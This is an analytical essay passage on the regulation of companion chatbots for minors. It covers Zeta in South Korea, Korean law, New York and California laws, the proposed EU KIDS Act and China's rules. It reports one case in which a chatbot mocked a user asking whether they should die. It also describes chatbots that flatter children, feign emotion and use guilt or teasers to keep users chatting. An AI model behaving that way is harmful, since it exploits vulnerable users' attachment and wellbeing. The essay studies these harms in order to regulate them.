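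On 11 October 2026, the day before the first of these hearings, Edaily reported that Zeta had generated sexual conversations involving underage characters. According to the report, Scatter Lab had responded with the planned time and spending limits and a system to block harmful conversations. Of these measures, only the blocking system addresses the sexual content, which a teenager can encounter in the first ten minutes of use despite the limits.

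Scatter Lab already had some protections in Zeta. The default Safe Mode is meant to exclude material harmful to young people, and only verified adults can turn on the freer "Unlimit" mode. Zeta also permanently displays a notice that the character is an AI, and directs users to counselling services if it repeatedly detects talk of suicide or self-harm.

At the hearing on 12 October, Kim Seon-min, a lawmaker from the Rebuilding Korea Party, described a test her office had run. The tester, using an account without adult verification and with Safe Mode on, asked whether they should die. The character mocked them for trying the same trick again, and the story continued to a death and a memorial. Ahn and Seo (2026), in *[2026 국감] AI 캐릭터챗, 보호모드 켜도 '자살 조롱'*, report that Kim was criticising several platforms, including Zeta and Crack. Safe Mode is Zeta's name for its default setting, but it isn't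 certain which app produced the reply.

An engaging reply in character was the wrong response to a request for help in a crisis, and designers should test such requests first. One conversation can't show how often a safeguard fails.

Kim Seon-min also criticised the authorities. Of 119 complaints about character chat, 76 were still under review, and some had been waiting for 494 days, since early June 2025. She asked for a deadline for handling complaints and a register of character-chat companies.

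### Content review and the App Store

On 21 October the Broadcasting Media Communications Review Commission, which reviews online content, met 15 operators of AI chat services. Park Soo-hyung (2026) reports in *AI 채팅서 성적 대화·선정적 캐릭터 확산...11월 심의* that the commission had found sexualised pictures and profiles for some characters, and that some services produced sexual descriptions in response to suggestive messages. The commission pointed out that the results depend on which model a company chooses and how it lets users set up characters and scenes. A company therefore can't place all the blame on the user who wrote the character.

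The commission asked the operators to:

- separate adult content clearly from the rest and label it as harmful to young people;
- check ages by a method such as phone verification instead of letting people type in an age;
- screen both what users write and what the AI answers;
- improve their systems for reporting harmful content.

The operators agreed that young people needed protection but said start-ups had too few staff to do all this easily. That is a fair point for a company with five employees, but a weaker one for Scatter Lab, whose app ranks third in the world by revenue.

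Zeta disappeared from Apple's App Store on 7 November. People who already had the app could keep using it, reinstall it and pay through it, while new users had to use the website. Scatter Lab said Apple had not given a specific reason, but it understood that the removal was connected with user-protection standards abroad. PolyBuzz, Tipsy Chat and Chai had also disappeared from the store in several countries since mid-October.

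Apple tightened its rules over the same weeks. On 16 October it clarified that developers must prevent and remove AI-generated sexual images of people who haven't consented. From 16 November it required a rating of at least 18 for apps whose virtual companions exchange romantic or sexual content with users. The new age rating can't fully explain Zeta's removal, because it took effect nine days after Zeta was removed, developers have until 12 January 2027 to declare such features, and Crack remained available throughout.

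For teenagers with iPhones, Apple's rating may matter more than the promised three-hour cap. Wrtn plans to raise Crack's iPhone rating from 15 to 18, which makes its plan for teenage users rather odd. But teenagers could still use a website, and Lee Na-yeon (2026), in *[AI는 지금] '19금' 캐릭터챗 심의 초읽기…업계, 청소년 보호 고삐*, reports the view that a higher rating alone will not solve the problem.

By 17 November the review commission had sent prior notices to several companies, including Scatter Lab and Wrtn. It was considering whether to designate their services' content as material harmful to young people, and was collecting the companies' views before deciding. Companies must normally label designated material and keep it from minors. Scatter Lab would have to shut out most of Zeta's 924,000 teenage users if the commission designated the whole service, but could keep them by improving its filter if only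 particular characters or stories were designated. As of early December 2026, the commission does not appear to have announced a decision.

Also on 17 November, Scatter Lab announced a Trust and Safety Team led by its chief executive, Edaily reported. The company said half of its main AI developers would work on models that check content and conversations. One set of checks will cover each story when a user creates it, when they release it and when Zeta shows it to others. Another model will monitor live conversations, using standards that depend on the user's age. Scatter Lab will also review user reports and regular samples of content.

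This plan is more serious than the limits on time and money because it deals with what characters say. Checking profiles in advance would not have been enough, since an innocent character can become sexual or cruel after 50 messages. Scatter Lab also promised regular reminders that users are talking to an AI, and guidance when Zeta detects talk of self-harm. In October it had described much the same guidance as already working, so it may have found that version inadequate. Nobody outside the company has yet shown how well the new system works.

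### What Korean law requires

South Korea's AI Framework Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its main requirement for a service like Zeta is disclosure. Under Article 31, a company must tell users in advance that its product uses generative AI and must label what the AI produces. The company must also clearly mark artificial sounds, images and video that are hard to tell from reality, although for creative works it can do this in a way that doesn't spoil them.

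These duties do little to address attachment. Zeta's users generally know that the characters are artificial, and the company already tells them so in a notice. The act does not limit how affectionate a character can be or require a company to check whether a user has come to depend on the character.

The act sets stricter duties for "high-impact" AI, including risk management plans, user protection measures and human oversight. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, published before the government issued the detailed rules, lists high-impact areas such as healthcare, energy and education. Companion chatbots are not among them, though the government can add other areas that significantly affect safety or basic rights. Separate safety duties apply to systems trained with computing power above a threshold, which a small model like Spotlight is unlikely to reach.

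The maximum fine is 30 million won, less than a third of what Scatter Lab paid over Iruda. The company's reported profit for the second quarter of 2025 averaged about that much every three days.

In July 2026 the National Assembly Research Service, which advises lawmakers, published a report by Kim Na-jeong on the risks AI chatbots pose to children and adolescents. Kim argues that continuous conversation, memory and emotional bonds can lead users to see a chatbot as someone they have a relationship with. She writes that letting people design the relationship they want can deepen their immersion, and mentions concerns that such services could replace human relationships or worsen isolation. She recommends managing these risks when companies design a service, whereas existing Korean law mostly deals with harmful content after it has appeared.

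Cho In-cheol, a Democratic Party lawmaker, had proposed two bills in June under the name "Our Children's AI Safety Package". One would amend the AI Framework Act to include the protection of children in national AI policy. The other would amend the law on information networks and set out protections for minors who use chatbots:

- checks on their age and identity, and consent from a legal guardian;
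- limits on how and how long they use chatbots;
- access to records of conversations and related information;
- a duty on companies to report and respond to emergencies involving suicide, self-harm, drugs or sexual exploitation.

The bills reached the science and communications committee's agenda on 8 September 2026. At the October audit, Lee Ju-hee called for similar measures because parents and teachers cannot see what happens when a child is alone with a chatbot. Kim Jong-cheol, chair of the media regulator, the Broadcasting Media Communications Commission, agreed in principle and promised to work on the necessary amendments, according to Ahn and Seo.

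The duty to respond to emergencies is the most useful part, since it applies to conversations like the one Kim Seon-min described. Access to records is riskier. A teenager who is being hit at home may confide in a chatbot because no parent will see the conversation, and would have good reason to stop if a parent could read it. Lawmakers would need to decide who can read the records and when.

The media regulator is also preparing two tools. One is a filter, based on its records of harmful content, that companies could add to their own services. The other is an age check that would show a company only whether someone is an adult, not their name or date of birth. This would help smaller companies and leave Scatter Lab with less personal data to protect.

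### Interactive fiction or companionship?

Scatter Lab calls Zeta "AI-native entertainment". Ha said that the company bases its standards on those for web novels and games, and the chief executive describes Zeta as a new kind of entertainment in which the user becomes the hero of the story. On this view, a teenager who argues with a gang boss character on Zeta is doing much the same thing as one who reads a story about a gang boss.

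Much about Zeta supports this view. The characters come from popular fiction, and many users write them as well as talk to them. Women and girls make up 65 per cent of users, and Jung's "hunch" is that they prefer stories told in text and write longer messages. Writing a long scene takes imagination, and many people who do it will no more believe the character is real than a novelist would. Regulators who treated every user as a lonely person in love with a machine would misunderstand much of what happens on Zeta.

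Lee Chang-ho, a senior researcher at the National Youth Policy Institute, replied that teenagers only watch a film or read a romance, but on Zeta they help create what happens. Lee considers acting out an erotic or violent scene more intense than watching one. Lee also said that teenagers use Zeta as a companion and "cannot tell where the algorithm ends and their own feelings begin."

Lee's first point is plausible but proves little by itself. People also act out violent scenes in tabletop games, usually without harm. The evidence doesn't fully support the second point. Lee's team surveyed nearly 6,000 secondary school pupils, most of whom spent around half an hour a day on generative AI, chiefly for homework. But the survey took place in early 2024, before the launch date usually given for Zeta. It shows that Zeta's users are unusual, but not how they feel about its characters.

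The comparison between Zeta and novels is weakest when it comes to how Zeta works. Scatter Lab keeps retraining Spotlight on the replies that users prefer, and the story has no ending. A novelist finishes the book and can't adjust the next page to keep a particular reader awake. Scatter Lab also applied its own age standard of 15 and over without outside review, while film companies don't rate their own films. If Zeta is fiction, that is a reason for an independent body to classify it, as happens with films and games.

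Each description probably fits some users. A girl who spends 40 hours a month on dozens of adventures is using Zeta much as others use novels. Someone who has spent 1,000 hours with one character looks more like the Replika users who had a chatbot partner. Scatter Lab could help settle the argument by publishing how users divide their hours among characters and how many return to the same one every night.

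## Laws on companion design and the dispute over responsibility

South Korea's AI Framework Act mainly requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI. The first American laws on companion chatbots similarly required notices, along with suicide protocols. In the autumn of 2026, New York and California went further by passing laws on how a chatbot may behave towards a child, and the European Commission proposed one. As recently as that May, Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, found that very few countries had proposed any legislation on AI companions.

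### Notices and crisis protocols

New York's first law on companion chatbots took effect on 5 November 2025. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) limits it to systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about feelings and continuing to talk about personal matters. It exempts any system designed and marketed primarily for efficiency, research or technical help. ChatGPT may therefore fall outside the law, although it is the most common AI partner on the Reddit forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI.

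The company must try to detect talk of suicide or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. Under *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025), it must also tell users that they are not communicating with a human at the start of a conversation (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours after that. *Section 1703 Enforcement* lets the attorney general seek up to $15,000 a day for violations.

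California's governor, Gavin Newsom, approved a similar law on 13 October 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, covers chatbots that are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", so a general assistant can qualify even if its maker didn't intend it as a companion. Companies must have a suicide protocol, and must say that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would take it for a human. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also take measures against sexually explicit images and remind the user every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, while New York left enforcement to the attorney general.

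Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, he promised to find an approach that did not "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether" for young people.

By 1 September 2026, twelve US states had laws on companion chatbots. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and the other nine were due to take effect in 2027. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) finds that all twelve require companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to have a protocol for suicidal users. Ten add protections for minors, often including measures against emotional manipulation. The differences between the laws matter to companies that operate nationwide. Washington forbids a chatbot to claim to be human to anyone, including adults. Connecticut bars companies from offering minors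 a chatbot if they could reasonably foresee that it "is capable of" certain harmful interactions, which is much harder to comply with than a requirement to take reasonable precautions.

### New York and California turn to design

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a second law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), applies to any generative AI that people talk to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". Customer service bots and research tools are exempt only if they can't respond on other topics, so the law almost certainly covers ChatGPT.

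The law lists twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature that companies may not provide to minors. Half of them bear directly on attachment. A chatbot may not:

- suggest that it is human, is alive or has human emotions;
- imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them;
- present anything as its own opinion, or make emotional appeals;
- flatter the user;
- raise the user's emotions without prompting;
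- use what the user revealed about their health or private life more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session.

The rest include encouraging self-harm, secrecy or isolation, and sexually explicit content. The attorney general can add other features that simulate companionship. Under the 2025 law, a chatbot counted as a companion partly because it remembered people and asked about their feelings unprompted. The new law largely forbids chatbots from doing either with minors, so it comes close to banning companion chatbots for them.

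The maximum penalty is $25,000 per violation, but the law doesn't define what counts as one violation. Four violations at that rate would cost a company more than Scatter Lab paid over Iruda. A court can also order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. South Korea's privacy regulator similarly ordered Alipay to destroy its model.

California's SB 1119, or "Adam's Law", became law on 10 September 2026, and most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027. According to the text published by CalMatters (2026), companies that allow child users must take "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour, including claiming to have emotions, simulating romantic interest, discouraging breaks and encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. By default, a child can chat for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day, without notifications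 or lasting memory, and only a parent can change these settings. The daily limit is an hour shorter than the one Scatter Lab promised for Zeta.

A company must also assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially changed chatbot. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm can sue, but emotional harm must amount to serious distress.

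SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's duties towards users known to be minors. If the deletion takes effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for new California laws, children will lose the break reminders six months before the new protections begin.

### The European proposal and China's rules

The European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. At the launch, technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

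Article 14 covers AI companions and general chatbots that minors can access. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) sets out its main duties. Providers must avoid features and behaviours that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, a chatbot may not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations unless safety requires it. Providers must assess risks before release and, unless they are micro or small companies, monitor them afterwards. A social network or game may not switch on a built-in chatbot automatically or display it prominently.

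Zarkos (2026), in *Article 14 of the Proposed EU KIDS Act*, points out that EU guidelines from 2025 already recommend that platforms not switch on AI features automatically for minors, but these are not binding. The proposed act would turn some of that advice into law, though the European Parliament and the member states must still approve it and may change it. Members of the Parliament's consumer committee have supported a minimum age of 16 for AI companions unless parents consent, according to the European Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*. The Commission proposed a minimum age for social media but chose to regulate the design of chatbots instead of setting one for them.

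China's rules against inducing emotional dependence, in force since July 2026, protect adults as well as minors. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China had published a draft that would require companies to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, let them leave without obstruction, and have a human take over when someone talked about suicide. Minors would need a guardian's consent for emotional companionship, and large services would need safety assessments.

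### A 15-year-old says good night

Suppose a 15-year-old tells a companion chatbot that they are going to bed, and it answers that it will be lonely without them. The table shows how the American laws and the European proposal would treat that reply.

| Law | If the user is 15 | If the user is an adult |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 2025 law | Allowed, with notices that the user isn't talking to a human | The same |
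| California's SB 243 | Allowed, with break reminders if the company knows the user's age | Allowed, with a notice if the user could mistake the chatbot for a human |
| New York's S9051B, from January 2027 | Forbidden | Allowed once the company has checked the user's age |
| California's SB 1119, from July 2027 | The company must take reasonable measures to prevent it | Allowed once the company has determined the user's age |
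| EU KIDS Act (proposed) | Forbidden if it is part of a design likely to create emotional dependencies | Probably allowed if minors can't access that version |

The reply suggests a human emotion, which New York's S9051B forbids "at any point" in an interaction, and it is probably also an emotional appeal. California treats the same words as a claim to be capable of emotion, and perhaps as discouraging a break. But a California company that had trained and tested its chatbot not to talk like this could defend itself if the chatbot still produced one such reply. It isn't clear that such precautions would help in New York.

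Under the European proposal, a single good-night message in which a chatbot says it is lonely would probably not be enough to count as a violation. A regulator would have to consider whether the chatbot regularly sent a child such messages, and whether it also said that it had missed the child or that nobody else understood them. Roeingh calls this a shift from what an AI says to what the interaction becomes.

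How these laws affect adults depends mostly on age checks. New York forbids companies to offer these features to anyone whose age they haven't checked by an accepted method, and ticking a box that says "I am over 18" doesn't count. If a 15-year-old gets past an accepted check, the company is not liable unless it actually knows the user's age. In California, a company can either determine users' ages or give everyone the child's version. The EU's existing AI Act prohibits some manipulative practices whatever the user's age, but a single message in which a chatbot says it is lonely is unlikely to qualify.

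A chatbot can also delay a goodbye by hinting that it has more to say, as in "Before you go, I have one more thing to tell you." In the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, this kind of hint kept people chatting longest. S9051B may well allow it, because it claims no feeling and makes no obvious emotional appeal. California's rule against discouraging breaks fits it better. A list of forbidden emotional phrases can therefore miss a more effective way to keep a child chatting.

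### "Likely to create emotional dependencies"

The European phrase addresses the central problem but is very hard to apply. Roeingh observes that a child may return to the same companion and find comfort in it without obvious harm, and that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

The word "likely" is also ambiguous. Suppose 2 per cent of teenagers become dependent on a chatbot within six months, and adding a feature raises this to 3 per cent. The feature is unlikely to make any particular teenager dependent, but on a service with 900,000 teenage users, about the number on Zeta, it would make 9,000 more of them dependent. The feature is lawful if "likely" refers to each child, but almost certainly unlawful if it refers to the whole group. The second reading makes more sense for a law meant to protect children in general, but lawmakers should specify it in the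 text.

A provider has to assess this risk before release, when no one has yet spent months using the product. It could start with simulated conversations like those in ImpactBench. These are cheap to run and can rule out the worst designs, but they can't show that a child will become dependent. California's law requires companies to cite the public benchmarks they consulted and, if they relied only on those, to justify doing so.

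Short trials with people come next, but they can mislead. If the British trial of warm and cold chatbots had ended after a few days, the researchers would have seen a popular product and little sign of trouble.

The best evidence would come from a randomised comparison lasting several months. A company could switch a feature off for some users, chosen at random, and leave it on for the others. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in dependence from 2 to 3 per cent, the number of people it needs in each group is roughly

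7.84 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) / (0.03 − 0.02)² ≈ 3,800.

That makes about 7,600 people, plus more to allow for dropouts. A service as large as Zeta could easily find them, but a start-up with 5,000 users could not. Deliberately giving children a feature that may harm them would be wrong, so a company should run the test by gradually withdrawing a feature they already have, since sudden changes hurt attached users.

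The outcome has to be dependence, shown for example by failed attempts to cut down or neglected friendships, not just long hours or fondness for the chatbot. Researchers should ask parents or teachers as well as users. They should also publish the measures in advance, so the company can't pick the most flattering one later.

These laws are weakest on small companies. The European proposal exempts them from monitoring after release, when harms that develop slowly would appear. California requires independent audits from 2029, but companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. Scatter Lab would be far below that threshold, judging by its 2025 revenue. A few dozen employees can run a chatbot for hundreds of thousands of teenagers, so exemptions should depend on the number of young users rather than on revenue or staff.

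Roeingh also notes that Article 14 does not expressly address training, although training can make a chatbot clingy without anyone intending it. This gap may be smaller than it seems, because the article covers a system's behaviour as well as its features. A provider could not excuse a clingy chatbot by saying that the chatbot had learned the behaviour from users' choices.

### Objections to the new laws

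*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, opposes age checks for all users. Under such checks, an adult who wanted to talk privately about a divorce would first have to prove their age to a company that will hold the conversation. Scatter Lab's handling of private messages shows why someone might hesitate to do that. Checks can also wrongly reject adults. If a check did so for 2 per cent of 5 million adults, 100,000 of them would get a chatbot made for children.

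To limit the intrusion, New York requires companies to offer at least one method of checking age that either doesn't require government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. Companies must also generally delete the information immediately after the check. If they comply, this answers part of the privacy objection. Ambrose would prefer an optional "child flag" that parents set once on a device and that apps must then respect. Adults wouldn't have to prove their age, but the flag wouldn't protect children whose parents never set it.

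New York bans "flattery or sycophancy" without saying how much praise is too much, while California bans only excessive praise that is "disproportionate to the context". Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that New York's wording leaves it unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports one of the forum's examples, a chatbot that tells a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." This could be encouragement for a child who has just disclosed abuse, or it could be prohibited flattery. California's wording is better because it at least allows praise that suits the occasion.

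New York's memory rule has a similar problem. In another of the forum's examples, a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar containing peanuts. The chatbot might not be allowed to use the earlier message to warn them. It might also have to ignore that the child had talked about suicide the night before. California and the European proposal both make exceptions for safety. New York's attorney general should try to fix this through the rules the office can issue. The case for strict limits on memory is weak anyway, since memory made little difference to attachment in the British trial.

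**Free speech.** Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, argues that S9051B's vague language raises First Amendment concerns, Brinsa reports. The ban on personal opinions looks most open to challenge. If a 17-year-old asks which of two poems is better, the chatbot cannot present an answer as its own view, but it can still explain what critics admire in each. The ban therefore restricts chatbots from pretending to have a personality more than it restricts any point of view. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's words count as speech, and the judge in the Garcia case left the question open.

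The Business Council, a New York business group, objected in its memo *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026) that an earlier version of the bill would effectively ban minors from useful tools. A company may well decide that blocking everyone under 18 is cheaper than rebuilding its chatbot. Alibaba and ByteDance did something similar in China when they closed their companion features to both adults and children.

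It is harder to judge what a lonely teenager might lose. Some students credited Replika with keeping them alive, and an American 16-year-old may feel the same about a chatbot that the new laws would change. But in the British trial, which included only adults, a warmer manner had no lasting health benefit. New York's law does not stop a chatbot from answering a teenager who asks for help, and California's law explicitly protects information about abuse, neglect and bullying. A plain but attentive chatbot may keep much of the benefit, though nobody has tested that on isolated teenagers.

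### Who should answer for the attachment?

Those who hold the maker responsible point out that it chose the chatbot's features. Goutbeek (2026), an AI fellow at the European Policy Centre in Brussels, argues that the effects of companions depend on design choices and business models. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's bill in the Assembly, said that lawmakers must regulate developers to prevent deaths like Adam Raine's, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. A report for the European Commission goes further and would make providers prove that their services are safe for minors, according to MLex's *Under-13s shouldn’t be allowed unsupervised social media use, report for EU says* (2026). Putting the burden of proof on providers makes sense where the evidence is in the company's own logs, since nobody else can run a six-month comparison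 on its users.

The best reply is that a maker doesn't control everything its chatbot says or how people feel about it. Users write many of the characters on Zeta, and the ChatGPT users who fell in love while working on a spreadsheet had not signed up for a companion. Makers therefore shouldn't have to answer for every attachment, but they can still answer for the features they choose and for what they do after seeing harm. OpenAI couldn't have stopped every user from loving GPT-4o, but it chose to remove the model without notice.

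Others hold that adults should be free to choose their own attachments. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, cited the principle of treating "adult users like adults" in October 2025, when he announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. Many of the users who protested against the loss of GPT-4o similarly argued that they should be able to choose whom they talk to. The argument is strong when applied to the bond itself, since a widower who enjoys talking to a chatbot every night should not need a regulator's permission to do so.

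But freedom to choose a companion includes freedom to leave it, and an app undermines that freedom when it responds to a goodbye with guilt or other pressure. Users can't consent in advance to tactics they don't know about. A rule for adults could allow romance and role-play but require companies to let users leave without pressure when they say goodbye. China's draft contained a duty of this kind, but S9051B and SB 1119 do not include one for verified adults. In *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*, Galissaire (2026) expects the Digital Fairness Act, which the EU is preparing, to address many of the design practices that the KIDS Act targets. The Digital Fairness Act could extend such protection to adults.

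Ambrose thinks that solutions for children should start with parents, who know their child better than a legislator does. Parents can notice lost sleep or a dropped friendship, which a company usually can't see. The think tank's paper also recommends teaching digital literacy, as Jeon Chang-bae did after the Iruda scandal.

Parents can only supervise the AI use they know about. In a YouGov survey in June 2026, 40 per cent of French 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general AI tools at least weekly, while parents' answers put the figure at 26 per cent. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports that 14 per cent of children that age who used AI confided in it. California allows for parents' limited knowledge by applying its strict settings even if no parent links an account. Attentive parents can loosen the settings, which otherwise stay in place. Schools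 can explain how chatbots keep people talking, but teachers are not there when pupils use them at bedtime.

App stores and operating systems are a fourth candidate, because they can check a person's age once for many apps. In October 2025 the Governor of California (2025) announced that he had signed AB 1043, a law by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks that requires them to send each app the user's age bracket. SB 1119 requires chatbot companies to use that signal. This should spare adults from handing documents to every chatbot they try, and small companies from building their own age checks.

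App store operators know roughly how old users are, but they don't see what a chatbot says to them. Removing an app, their main sanction, is also crude, because existing users could keep talking to the same characters after Apple removed Zeta.
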